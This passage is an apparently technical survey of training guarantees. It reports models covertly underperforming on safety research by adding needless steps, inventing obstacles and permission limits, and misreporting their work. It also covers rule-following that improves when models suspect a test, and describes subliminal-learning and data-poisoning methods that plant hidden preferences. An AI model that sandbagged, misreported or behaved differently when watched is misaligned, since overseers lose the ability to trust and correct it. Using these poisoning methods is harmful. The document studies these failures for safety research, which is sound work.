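Suppose a model has two weights, p and q, which both start at 0. Its answer to the task is p + 2q, and the correct answer is 5. It also has an unused side output, 3p − q. With a learning rate of 0.1 and half the squared error as the loss, one step of training on the task moves the teacher to p = 0.5 and q = 1, which changes its side output from 0 to 0.5. The student starts from the same initial weights and is trained only on the side output, with 0.5 as the target. One step moves it to p = 0.15 and q = −0.05, and its answer to the task rises from 0 to 0.05, towards 5. If the side output were q − 3p instead,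 the teacher's side output would be −0.5 and the student would take exactly the same step. But a student that started from p = 1 and q = 0 would move to p = 0.25 and q = 0.25, and its answer would fall from 1 to 0.75, away from 5.

*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the theorem applies only near the shared starting weights. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the student keeps moving in a helpful direction over a whole run. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested this on a small classifier of handwritten digits with ten outputs for the digits and three spare outputs. The teacher learned the digits in the usual way. The student saw only random-noise images and learned to match the teacher's three spare outputs.

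Over 100 runs, the students classified 55% of real digits correctly on average, compared with 10% for guessing. Their updates were almost at right angles to those that would have reduced the error on digits fastest, but on 78% of steps they had a small component in that direction. When Kitkana and Arora removed this component from each update, accuracy fell to 10%, although the students matched the spare outputs as well as before. A person could study the noise images closely without discovering that this student would learn to read digits from them. Noise works better than real images here, which Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, attribute to noise affecting all the directions in which the shared layers can vary, including those that matter for the task.

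### How common the effect is

Researchers have disagreed about when subliminal learning happens in language models. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) tied it to LoRA fine-tuning, in which a setting called the rank determines the number of added weights. For a block of 1,000 by 1,000 weights, a rank-1 addition has 2,000 adjustable numbers, whereas full fine-tuning adjusts all one million. They found that traits transferred most strongly at middle ranks and not at all under full fine-tuning. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also reports no transfer under full fine-tuning, in three models. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports that transfer does occur under full fine-tuning when the teacher's bias comes from a vector added to its internal values instead of from a prompt.

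Feng and colleagues resolved part of this by tuning the learning rate separately for each rank. With 25,800 number lists from a cat-loving teacher, a rank-1 student named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, while a fully fine-tuned student did so 3% of the time. Transfer fell steadily as the rank rose between these extremes, so the peak at middle ranks came from the earlier choice of learning rates. The effect still occurs under full fine-tuning but needs orders of magnitude more data, and developers of large models have a great deal of it.

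Feng and colleagues had expected that keeping a student's weights close to their original values would protect it from transfer, but penalising the size of the change made transfer much stronger. They tentatively suggest that such constraints favour simple solutions, and that "like cats" is a simpler way to fit the numbers than memorising them.

Tests can miss an acquired trait too. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves. During fine-tuning, the system prompt (standing instructions at the start of a conversation) told the Qwen model that it was ChatGPT. When tested with the same prompt, it mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers. The figure was 13.0% with an empty prompt and 0.9% with Qwen's usual prompt. Before fine-tuning, it was 8.9%. An auditor who tested the model only with its usual prompt would have concluded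 that it had a bias against wolves.

### Can an auditor vet data at all?

Refusing data written by other models, or at least by models with the same starting weights, would stop the owl experiment but not logit-linear selection, a method Feng and colleagues also studied. The attacker takes an existing collection of answer pairs, each with a preferred and a rejected answer, and scores each pair by how much a hidden instruction such as "you love owls" would raise a model's relative preference for the preferred answer. If that answer is twice as likely as the rejected one without the instruction and three times as likely with it, the pair scores ln 3 − ln 2, or about 0.41. The attacker keeps only the highest-scoring pairs. Training on them can pass on the preference for owls, even though the attacker didn't write or alter any of the pairs.

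Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, used no teacher. They drew numbers between 0 and 999 with Python's random-number function and trained a small Llama model to continue lists of them. For each number, they estimated how much training on it would push the model towards naming the elephant as its favourite animal. They then retrained the model on the same lists, but excluded from the loss the 27% of numbers that pushed it hardest away from that answer. The share of answers naming the elephant rose from 17% to 80%.

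These numbers are random by construction, so no number inherently promotes a preference for elephants. The most effective numbers vary between models, and even between seeds and data orders for the same training recipe. A data set's effect therefore depends on the weights being trained, so an auditor can't keep one list of suspicious examples that applies to every model.

Vetting is still useful for catching poisoned examples that say something harmful, and it sometimes catches subtler ones. In a variant called phantom transfer, a teacher with a hidden preference answers ordinary instructions, and the preference can pass to unrelated models even after a filter has removed every answer that mentions its object. Feng and colleagues note that people and language models can often still detect the preference by reading the filtered answers, which probably explains why it can pass between unrelated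 models. But an auditor who reads the data and finds nothing has only weak evidence that it carries no trait like the owl preference. EFE reports that Cloud and colleagues studied simple preferences and called for research on more complex traits, so nobody yet knows how much could pass this way.

### How a written specification enters training

Developers don't rely on data alone. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec and Anthropic a constitution for its Claude models. Both are behavioural specifications, which describe in ordinary language how a model should act, for instance whose instructions take priority and when it should refuse. (Proposals for provably safe AI rely on formal specifications instead.)

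A specification can affect the weights only after someone turns it into training examples or scores. OpenAI's deliberative alignment method trains a model to reason about a specification before it acts. The model first answers requests with the relevant text in its prompt. It then trains on its own reasoning and answers, without that text in the prompt, so that it learns to recall the rules. During later reinforcement learning, another model that can see the text scores the answers.

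In constitutional AI, Anthropic's original method from 2022, a model criticised and revised its own answers according to written principles and was then trained on the revisions. It also judged which of two answers fitted the principles better, and those judgements supplied the rewards for reinforcement learning. Anthropic has since replaced the short list of principles with a much longer constitution, which Claude uses to write and rank training examples.

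With either method, the document determines some of the data and rewards. A model can learn something unintended from these, as it can from any other data and rewards. The scoring model may also misapply the document, which adds a new source of error.

### How far models follow the documents

In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, trained the OpenAI models o3 and o4-mini on a short specification against covert actions, which OpenAI defined as deliberately withholding or distorting information that matters for the task. Across 26 evaluations, the rate of covert actions fell from 13.0% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. The training had targeted only one type of covert behaviour, so this is good evidence that a written specification can change behaviour well beyond its training examples.

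Apollo Research reports that the models still sometimes acted covertly, either without considering the specification or after considering it. In a few very rare cases, they made up principles or badly misrepresented the real ones. The share of samples in which they mentioned that they might be in a test also rose, from 2.3% to 4.5% for o3 and from 0.9% to 5.5% for o4-mini. Some of the improvement may therefore come from models behaving better when they suspect a test, and that part would not carry over to ordinary use.

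Results for newer models are mixed. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI dropped a planned release in October 2026 because the model sometimes continued without asking permission and misreported what it had done. The system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released later, is quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. It reports that the model matched GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, but more often left out known obstacles when reporting on its work and showed more signs of recognising evaluations. Developers can also measure only the failures they have thought of. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a long-running model after it failed in ways that existing evaluations had not captured.

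### Wrong, ambiguous or not learned

When a model behaves badly despite a specification, the fault may lie in the document or in the training. For example, a model might handle refunds for a shop. If it is told to refund anyone who complains, and doing so loses the shop money, the specification was wrong and the model followed it. If it is told to be generous to customers and to protect the shop's income, the specification is ambiguous, because two reasonable readers could disagree about a particular refund. If it is told to refund purchases up to 30 days old and it refunds one after 45 days, the specification was clear and the model has not learned it. More training on the same document could help only in this last case.

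Real specifications contain many ambiguities. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) describes over 300,000 scenarios in which a model has to favour one value over another. Twelve leading models answered them, and in the scenarios where their answers differed most, the models violated the specification 5 to 13 times as often as elsewhere. The scenarios exposed principles that contradict each other, passages open to several interpretations, and rules too coarse to separate a good answer from a mediocre one.

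Those high violation rates are partly caused by the documents themselves, because when two principles conflict, any answer violates one of them. *Mind the Gap* (2026) observes that annotators and training algorithms settle such conflicts when they rank a model's answers, which gives them considerable discretion. The outcome then depends on decisions that are not in the specification, and models trained to follow the same specification can resolve the same conflict differently.

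Checking where models disagree is an easy way to find ambiguities, but it won't find a rule that is clear and wrong, since all the models may follow it. It could also miss a clear rule that all the models failed to learn in the same way.

### Covert underperformance in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's November 2026 report *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* describes how GPT-6 Astra broke a fairly clear rule for reasons OpenAI could not establish. At release, OpenAI had found the model less likely overall than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to violate security and safety restrictions. But OpenAI's researchers noticed that it did poor work on safety research. It added unnecessary preliminary steps, abandoned working solutions, and reported obstacles that did not exist or that it had caused.

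To measure this, OpenAI wrote pairs of coding tasks. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, the two versions of each task had the same technical content and differed only in names, comments and documentation, which presented the work either as safety research or as research on making models more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety version and 16% in the capabilities version, while GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap. An aggregate score had improved from one model to the next, but the newer model had a new fault that the score did not cover.

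OpenAI then removed groups of runs to see what would close the gap:

| Runs included | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All | 6 |
| Without open refusals | 5 |
| Also without runs whose reasoning showed a decision to withhold help secretly | 4.7 |
| Also without runs whose reasoning expressed any ethical doubt | 0.75 |

Ethical doubt is therefore closely associated with the poor work, though in most cases Astra's written reasoning contained no decision to do less. An instruction to be careful made the gap 50% larger. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was strategically trying to obstruct safety research. It considers excessive caution the simplest explanation, but doesn't rule out motives that didn't appear in the reasoning.

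Some of these tasks, such as training another model to evade a monitor, look like things a model should refuse, and a specification may well be ambiguous about them. But OpenAI's position is that a model may refuse only if it tells the user. In thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda likewise says that an aligned model would simply tell the user it didn't want to help. Astra's secrecy is therefore a case of a model not learning a clear specification.

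OpenAI looked for the source in two stages of training. During reinforcement learning, the gap grew from almost nothing to 6 points. In certain tests, one automatic grader used at that stage scored covert withholding higher than both open refusal and full help, but OpenAI could not establish that this grader was the cause. In supervised fine-tuning, one data set made a model more likely to invent restrictions on its permissions and to stop work on safety grounds. Further experiments did not show that this data set alone explained the behaviour.

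The most suggestive experiment subtracted the weight change associated with that data set from the finished model, and the gap disappeared. But the resulting model is not the one that training without the data set would have produced, because every later update would have started from different weights. OpenAI therefore still could not identify the cause.

OpenAI ran the training itself and had access to the code, data, graders and intermediate weights. It would have learned nothing new from a zero-knowledge proof of the whole run. Outsiders who received such a proof would have been in a worse position than OpenAI to explain Astra's behaviour, and OpenAI failed to explain it.

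### A science of generalisation

Training data do tell us something about behaviour. Models fine-tuned on bad financial advice become worse, and models trained on a specification mostly follow it. In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) start from the problem of underspecification and conclude that alignment needs a mathematical science of how structure in the data produces structure inside the model, and how that internal structure determines behaviour on new inputs.

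Some results already look like parts of such a science. Long and Paulo ranked the random numbers by their estimated influence and left out a different tenth each time. The model's preference for elephants rose steadily, from 1% without the most favourable tenth to 50% without the least favourable. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, found that the gradients from a biased teacher's data correlate with the vector that produced the bias, even though the data look innocent. For emergent misalignment, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, used a model's internal values before fine-tuning to partly predict which questions it would answer badly afterwards.

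So an auditor who has the starting weights as well as the data can do much better than one who only reads the data. How much better depends on when the auditor has to make the prediction. Long and Paulo got their best results with influence estimates from a model that had already trained on all the numbers. With estimates from the untrained model, the same procedure raised the elephant's share from 17% to only 25–28%. An auditor who wants to approve a data set before an expensive training run has only these weaker estimates.

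Anyone using these methods also needs to know what to look for. Long and Paulo asked about elephants, and Hadley and Gultepe compared their gradients with a vector they had chosen. Kitkana and Arora could block the transfer of digit recognition because they had a set of labelled digits to compute the direction to remove, and they acknowledge that such labels won't always exist. Before August 2026, few people would have thought to ask whether a data set would make a model write worse code when the variable names suggested safety research.

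A better science could narrow both gaps, and some of its results might be exact. But to serve as a theorem about the method, a result would have to hold for every training run, or for a stated share of runs, and cover the final weights. The theorem on subliminal learning is exact enough, but it covers only one small training step from shared starting weights.

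## Properties that the training method does guarantee

Some theorems cover the final weights of a whole training run, but they establish only modest properties. Some of these properties hold for any weights, some hold for every data set close to the declared one, and some hold only for most seeds or most samples of data.

### Architectures that work for any weights

The strongest guarantees come from the architecture. If an architecture has a property for every setting of its weights, then the model with weights W* has it too, regardless of the training data or any bugs in the training code.

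Suppose a bank wants a credit score that never falls when an applicant's income x rises. It can use the network

f(x) = v₁²·ReLU(u₁²·x + b₁) + … + vₘ²·ReLU(uₘ²·x + bₘ)

where training sets every u, v and b. Take any two incomes x ≤ x′. Squares are never negative, so uⱼ²·x + bⱼ is at most uⱼ²·x′ + bⱼ. Replacing negative numbers with 0, as ReLU does, keeps that order. So does multiplying by vⱼ², and so does adding up the m terms. Therefore f(x) ≤ f(x′) for all weights.

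This proof also holds with rounded arithmetic. Rounding never reverses the order of two numbers, so each rounded step preserves their order, provided the machine adds the terms in the same sequence for both incomes and no overflow produces "not a number".

The guarantee narrows the bank's choice of functions. Every f of this form can get steeper as income rises but never flatter, so it can't represent a score that levels off. Joseph Sill's monotonic networks, from the 1990s, avoid that restriction by taking maxima and minima over groups of linear functions that never slope downwards.

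An architecture can also limit how much a network's output changes when its input changes. A function is Lipschitz with constant L if moving the input by a distance d moves the output by at most L·d. ReLU has constant 1, and a chain of functions has a constant of at most the product of their constants. If every layer divides its weight matrix by the largest factor by which that matrix can stretch an input, the whole network has a constant of at most 1.

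Suppose such a network scores "cat" 0.6 above every other label on some photograph. A change of size d can lower the top score by at most d and raise another by at most d, so no change smaller than 0.3 alters the label. The training method guarantees the Lipschitz bound but not the 0.6 lead, which depends on the weights and the photograph. A useless network that gives every photograph the same scores also satisfies the bound. Even the bound depends on correct code. Power iteration, a common way to compute the stretching factor, approaches it from below, so a program that stops early divides the weights by too small a number, and the network can exceed the bound.

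The simplest guarantee of this kind limits the output. If a dosing system ends with the formula 10·σ(z), where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, it never recommends more than 10 ml, though it may still recommend 10 ml for a patient who needs 1 ml.

All these properties are simple relations between numbers. No known architecture rules out deception for every setting of its weights, partly because nobody can write the absence of deception as a formula.

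### Every run on slightly altered data

Proving a theorem about gradient descent itself requires tracking how the weights change during training. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) does this for runs in which someone may have tampered with the data. The method fixes the initial weights, the order of the examples and settings such as the learning rate, then computes a set Θ that contains the final weights of every run whose data differ from a known data set within stated limits, for instance in at most n examples. If every choice of weights in Θ gives the right answer on some input, no tampering within those limits can make the trained model get that input wrong.

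This weakens the faithful-run premise. An auditor only has to know that the trainer's data differs from the known set by at most n examples, rather than exactly which data the trainer used.

The simplest version of the method keeps a lowest and a highest possible value for each weight. The earlier model has a single weight w, which starts at 1 and is trained on the example x = 2 with correct answer 6. Each step replaces w with w − 0.1·(8w − 4y), where y is the answer in the data. Suppose an attacker can change y to any value between 5.5 and 6.5.

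| Step | Values of w the attacker can reach | Interval bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.40 to 2.80 | 2.40 to 2.80 |
| 2 | 2.68 to 3.16 | 2.36 to 3.48 |
| 3 | 2.74 to 3.23 | 1.78 to 4.19 |

The interval bound always contains the reachable values, so it is valid, but by the third step it is almost five times too wide. This is because interval arithmetic treats the two occurrences of w in the update as unrelated numbers. It computes the lowest new w by subtracting the gradient at the highest old w from the lowest old w, although no single run has both.

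Interval bounds typically add less than a twofold overhead to training. Sosnin and colleagues also wrote the whole training run as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem with both yes-or-no and continuous variables. This avoids much of the extra width but takes far longer. For a model with 10 weights, 128 training points and one flipped label, the total width of the bounds fell from 339.7 to 15.3, while computation time rose from 2.2 seconds to 54 minutes.

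*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) includes the test predictions in the same program, so its solution is the attacker's best possible result. The models have a single linear layer. In one experiment with 100 training points, the solver finished within an hour only if the attacker could flip fewer than six labels. Earlier methods guaranteed only 0% accuracy in all of the paper's test settings, so this is progress, but on very small problems.

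Interval bounds have been applied to somewhat larger networks, mainly when training changes only the last layers. *Abstract Gradient Training* tests them on a small image classifier that was pretrained on retinal scans and whose final layer was then fine-tuned to recognise one more condition. Each batch had 6,000 scans, half of them showing the new condition. The guaranteed accuracy stayed above that of the pretrained model until about 600 labels per batch could be wrong. Backdoors were much harder to exclude. When an attacker could shift each pixel of a test image by 0.009, the guaranteed accuracy on such images fell below 50%, even if nobody had tampered with the training data.

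The bounds became looser as networks grew wider or deeper, and tighter with larger batches, where a fixed number of bad examples has less influence. On handwritten digits, an older method that trains 3,000 models on separate parts of the data and combines their predictions by vote gave stronger guarantees in every comparison. The older method took about 20 hours, while the interval method took a few seconds.

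Voting among models works with any learning algorithm because the guarantee doesn't require analysing gradient descent. Suppose an attacker has altered 10 of 10,000 training examples, and each of very many models trains on 50 examples drawn at random from that set. A model's sample contains an altered example with probability 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 4.9%. The attack can therefore change at most 4.9% of the votes, so a label that leads by more than 9.8 percentage points still wins.

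In *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, Rose and Oprea (2026) add random noise to the sampled data and to the test input. Their certificates can then cover an attacker who alters some training examples by a limited amount and also changes the input at test time. These guarantees apply only to the models' vote, so a developer who releases just one model can't rely on them.

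### Certified training

Certified training aims at robustness to small changes in the input. Despite its name, the proof comes after training.

Suppose a model labels an input (x₁, x₂) by whether its score, w₁·x₁ + w₂·x₂, is positive, and an attacker can shift each coordinate by up to 0.5. The attacker can lower the score by at most 0.5·(|w₁| + |w₂|). On the input (1, 0.5), the weights (3, −2) and (2, 0) both give a score of 2, so an ordinary loss is the same for both. But the attacker can lower the first score to −0.5, which changes the label, and the second only to 1. Certified training computes the loss from the worst score, or from a bound on it for deeper networks, so (2, 0) has the lower loss.

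Networks trained this way are usually much easier to prove robust. But the optimiser may fail to reduce the worst-case loss on some examples, and the loss covers only the training inputs. Certifying a new input still requires computing the bound with the finished weights, and a proof of the training run would add nothing to that check. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that such certificates are rigorous but often conservative.

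### Differential privacy

Privacy does depend on the procedure. Differential privacy, as defined earlier, compares runs of a method M on two data sets, D and D′, that differ in one record. The more general form, called (ε, δ)-differential privacy, requires for every set S of possible weights that

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The added δ allows a small probability of exceeding the limit that ε sets.

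Let S be the set of weights with which a model completes "Alice suffers from" with her real illness. Suppose 1% of training runs without Alice's record would produce weights in S by chance. If ε is 1 and δ is 0, then at most e × 1%, or about 2.7%, of runs with her record would do so.

If k records differ, we can apply the inequality k times, changing one record at a time, and the factor grows to e^(kε). For the same 1% outcome and ε = 1:

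| Records that differ | Highest possible probability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.4% |
| 3 | 20% |
| 4 | 55% |

For five records the formula gives 148%, which is no limit. A family of five as a group, or one person with five records, therefore gets almost no protection. The definition also allows a model to learn about Alice from other people's records. If those records show that smoking causes cancer, the model can estimate her risk from the fact that she smokes, whether or not she took part.

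The same inequality limits the effect of tampering with the training data, and Rose and Oprea list several methods that use it this way. Suppose 0.01% of clean training runs produce weights with some fault. With ε = 1, an attacker who alters five records can raise that share to at most 1.5%. If the attacker alters ten records, the bound exceeds 100% and so no longer limits the share.

### Clip, add noise, account

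In 2016 Martín Abadi and colleagues published the standard algorithm for training neural networks privately, DP-SGD. Each step works as follows:

1. Draw a random batch and compute a separate gradient for each example.
2. Shrink every gradient longer than a fixed length C to length C.
3. Add up the shrunken gradients, add random noise with standard deviation σ·C to every coordinate of the sum, and divide by the batch size.
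4. Update the weights with the result, and add the step's privacy cost to a running account.

With C = 1, clipping shortens the gradient (3, 4), which has length 5, to (0.6, 0.8). Including Alice's record therefore moves the sum by a distance of at most 1, however unusual the record is. If the noise is several times larger than that, someone who sees the update can hardly tell whether her record was in the batch.

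The accounting matters because training takes many steps. If each of 1,000 steps has ε = 0.01, simple addition gives a total of 10. But because of the noise, which of the two data sets looks more likely changes from step to step, so the losses partly cancel. A standard theorem reduces the total to about 1.6 if we accept a δ of 10⁻⁵. Abadi and colleagues' accounting method gives an even tighter bound for this algorithm.

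The proof uses only the size of the clipped gradients, the random choice of batches and the noise. Unlike most theorems about training, it applies to large networks because it doesn't require a convex loss, a particular architecture or any knowledge of the final weights.

The noise makes models less accurate. In 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a language model with a billion weights that it had trained with differential privacy from the start, with ε of at most 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Google reported that it performed about as well as models trained without differential privacy five years earlier. The guarantee applies to single sequences, so it protects a fact much less if the fact appears in many of them.

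### Why one file of weights is neither private nor non-private

Suppose a survey asks a sensitive yes-or-no question, and a random device secretly makes each respondent tell the truth 73% of the time and lie 27% of the time. The ratio of these probabilities is about 2.7, so the survey has ε = 1. A respondent could also answer "yes" in a survey where everyone always tells the truth and so has no protection. The two surveys differ in how often each true answer leads to a "yes", which nobody can determine from a single response.

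A training run with noise and a run without it could in principle produce the same weights W*, so the weights alone can't prove which method was used. If an inspector extracts Alice's record from W*, that is evidence that the method wasn't private, but a private method can also produce such weights with a small probability. To show that W* came from a private method, a developer needs the privacy theorem, correct code, a run that followed the code, and noise that was random.

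The code for a training method may not implement it correctly. In 2022 Florian Tramèr and colleagues audited published code for a new private training method, whose developers had claimed an ε of 0.21 for a model trained on handwritten digits. In such an audit, researchers train many models with a chosen example and many without it, then look for a test that tells the two groups apart. If a test picks out 5% of the models trained with the example and 0.2% of the others, the ratio is 25, so ε must be at least ln 25, or about 3.2, when δ is negligible.

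Tramèr and colleagues showed with 99.99999999% confidence that the real ε was at least 2.79. A bug made the code add too little noise. Ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal such a bug, because less noise makes a model more accurate.

SampCert, a library that researchers at Amazon and several universities wrote in Lean, removes one source of these errors. Its programs draw random noise, and over 12,000 lines of machine-checked proof establish that the noise follows the right distribution and that basic methods built on these programs are private. Amazon Web Services uses SampCert in its own privacy products. Ilya Mironov found in 2012 that a common way of drawing noise in floating-point arithmetic can never produce certain values, and that the gaps can reveal the secret number the noise was added to. SampCert avoids this problem by drawing whole numbers. It does not verify a training program,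 so a developer who uses it could still clip the gradients wrongly or ask for too little noise.

### Unlearning

Privacy laws such as the EU's GDPR can require a company to delete a person's data, perhaps including the data's influence on a trained model. Sosnin and colleagues explain that exact unlearning means producing the model that retraining without those data would have produced. Approximate unlearning requires only a statistically similar model. Differentially private training provides approximate unlearning automatically, though often with a large loss of accuracy.

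Inspecting a model's weights can't establish whether the developer retrained it after a deletion request. Suppose a model's only weight is the average of its training examples. If the examples are 30, 40 and 50, the weight is 40. If the person who contributed the 40 asks for deletion and the developer retrains on 30 and 50, the weight is still 40, just as it would be if the developer had ignored the request.

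Anvith Thudi and colleagues argued in 2022 that unlearning in neural networks is well defined only for algorithms, not for weights. They took records of training runs and replaced batches that contained a certain example with batches that lacked it, choosing replacements that kept the updates almost the same. The same weights could then apparently have come from training with or without the example. A developer can prove that it carried out a particular deletion procedure, but not that the weights contain no trace of the data.

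In 2023 Teodora Baluta and colleagues proved that, at the training steps they tested, no other batch could have produced exactly the same weights. A complete and exact record of a run may therefore rule out a forgery that only almost reproduces the weights. But that record is evidence about the run, and the final weights alone still aren't enough to rule out such a forgery.

Reachable-weight bounds can provide a narrower guarantee that may matter more in practice. If all the weights that training could reach after removing up to n examples give the same answer to a query, retraining without those examples would not change the answer. Sosnin and colleagues suggest that a company could keep such a model online while deletion requests arrive, as long as there are fewer than n requests and every query passes this check. Their bounds were tighter for removed data than for altered or replaced data.

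### Generalisation bounds

A model can also do badly because its training data were an unlucky sample. Generalisation bounds limit the difference between a model's error on its training data and its average error on new inputs from the same source. These bounds hold with a stated probability over the random draw of the training data.

One version has a short proof. Fix a code for describing weight files before seeing the data, and let b be the number of bits that a file takes in it. For a file chosen in advance, the probability that its true error exceeds its error on n independent examples by more than t is at most e^(−2nt²). Training chooses the file after seeing the data, so we need a statement that holds for all files at once. Allow each file a failure probability of δ·2^(−b). If no description is the beginning of another, these probabilities add up to at most δ. Setting e^(−2nt²) equal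 to δ·2^(−b) and solving for t shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every file satisfies

true error ≤ training error + √((b·ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

PAC-Bayes bounds generalise this to weights with a random element (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"). Let P be a distribution over weights, fixed before seeing the data, and Q the distribution after training. The divergence KL(Q‖P), measured in nats, is a measure of how far training has moved Q from P. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average errors of weights drawn from Q satisfy

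true error ≤ training error + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / 2n)

Suppose a developer has 50,000 examples, a divergence of 5,000 nats and a training error of 2%, and wants 95% confidence. The square-root term is √(5,009/100,000), or about 22.4%, so the true error is at most about 24%. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) uses a tighter form of the bound, which gives about 15% for the same numbers. Even the 15% bound requires a very simple model, because in the description-length version 5,000 nats correspond to about 7,200 bits, or 900 bytes, far less than the weights of any modern network take up.

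Neither formula depends on the training algorithm, so using the bounds requires no theorem about the method and no proof that the run followed it. The bounds hold even if the training code was buggy or the trainer dishonest, as long as the examples are independent draws and nobody used them to choose P or the code for describing files.

### Certificates for fine-tuned language models

Lamb and colleagues made the description short enough by counting only what fine-tuning changes. They started from existing safety judges, which are language models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights that classify other models' answers as safe or unsafe. In the smallest version for an 8-billion-weight judge, fine-tuning sets one number in each of 32 layers. The numbers take 2 bits each and share a 16-bit scale, for a total of 80 bits.

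On a benchmark with about 300,000 examples, the most compact method guaranteed an error of at most 17–23%, depending on the judge. Ordinary LoRA fine-tuning guaranteed nothing, because its changes took 0.8 million to 28 million bits to describe. In tests, the compact judges' error rates were 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points higher. The guarantee assumes that the original judge did not depend on the benchmark, so it would not hold if the judge's developers had already trained it on those examples.

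In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) obtained similar guarantees for a 4-billion-weight model on mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. They first used reinforcement learning to train an ordinary LoRA addition, then trained a tiny one to imitate it. The tiny version kept 84–97% of the first one's accuracy, and its guaranteed accuracy was within 6–11% of the measured figure. They could use any procedure to find the weights, because the bound depends only on the result.

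*Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker, 2026) analyses the training method, using abstract gradient training to bound how much the loss on an input can change if someone replaces one training example. If that amount is very small, the model can't depend heavily on having memorised particular examples. The theorem requires a bound for typical data sets as well as the one at hand. The paper therefore also bounds how quickly that amount can change as more examples change, then applies a correction, which is a factor of about 3.9 at the default setting and 95% confidence.

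These bounds are orders of magnitude tighter than earlier provable ones for small image classifiers and for single layers trained on top of language models, but they loosen as networks get deeper. They limit the gap between training error and true error only on average over all the data sets the developer might have drawn, so the gap for the particular W* could be larger.

A developer with data to spare can more easily bound the true error by testing the model on examples that play no part in training. If there are 10,000 independent examples, then with 95% confidence the true error is at most 1.2 percentage points above the error on those examples, however many weights the model has. Bounds from training data are useful mainly where labelled examples are too scarce to set aside, which is the case Lamb and colleagues emphasise.

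Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2026), in *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness*, argue that nobody can certify generalisation directly because the true distribution is unknown. That claim seems too strong if a bound with 95% confidence counts as a certificate, but they are right that such bounds are often too loose to be useful for ordinary networks. They propose certifying a substitute. They take a short series of small random steps from the finished weights and measure how sharply the training loss can rise after each one.

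A zero-knowledge proof of this measurement took 89 minutes for the image classifier VGG-11, compared with an estimated 118,671 hours for proving the training run. The measurement also identified overfitted and backdoored models that had passed ordinary accuracy tests. The proof establishes the measurement, but the evidence linking the measurement to performance on new data is mostly correlations in experiments.

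### Rare and unfamiliar inputs

Every generalisation bound described here applies to average error. A model with a true error of at most 15% could still always be wrong about a group that makes up a tenth of its users. Even a bound of zero would not rule out a backdoor, because if the trigger never appears in honest data, wrong answers to it add nothing to the average error. If a model answers a billion questions, an error rate of one in a million still means a thousand wrong answers, all of which could be dangerous.

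The average also applies only to inputs from the same source as the examples. For a safety judge, Lamb and colleagues count a new system prompt, different sampling settings or a change in what users ask as a new source, and their certificate no longer holds. An attacker who searches for answers that the judge misclassifies also creates a new source.

Zhu and colleagues show that a labelled sample from the new source gives a new bound, with no penalty for description length if the weights were already fixed. A company can use this when it moves its model from one known task to another, but not for inputs that nobody anticipated, since nobody can collect a sample of them in advance.

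## Verifying the weights directly or explaining them as they form

An auditor can also examine the finished weights, W*, without considering how they were trained. A proof about W* holds whether or not the training code was correct, the run followed it, or the data was clean. The auditor still needs a formula for the property, and finding the proof can take more computing power than anyone has.

### Interval bounds on two neurons

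To prove that every input in a set gives an output with a certain property, a verifier usually searches the set for a counterexample, as *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* explains. If the search covers the whole set and finds none, the property holds. The set normally contains too many inputs to try one by one, so the search has to handle many at once.

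The simplest way is to compute with ranges instead of single numbers. Abstract gradient training does this for weights that change during training, whereas here the weights are fixed and the input varies. Suppose a network receives a car's offset x from the centre of its lane, in metres, and computes

h₁ = ReLU(x), h₂ = ReLU(−x), output = h₁ + h₂

The output is the car's distance from the centre. We want to prove that it never exceeds 1.5 when x lies between −1 and 1. Each neuron then has a value between 0 and 1, so interval arithmetic puts the output between 0 and 2, and the proof fails even though the true maximum is 1. The neurons can't both reach 1, because x would have to be 1 and −1 at once, but the intervals don't record that the neurons share an input.

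Splitting the range fixes this. When x is between 0 and 1, h₂ is 0, and when x is between −1 and 0, h₁ is 0, so the output is at most 1 in both cases. But in a larger network, a verifier may have to split on every neuron whose sign the bounds don't determine, and 100 such neurons can produce up to 2¹⁰⁰ cases, or about 10³⁰.

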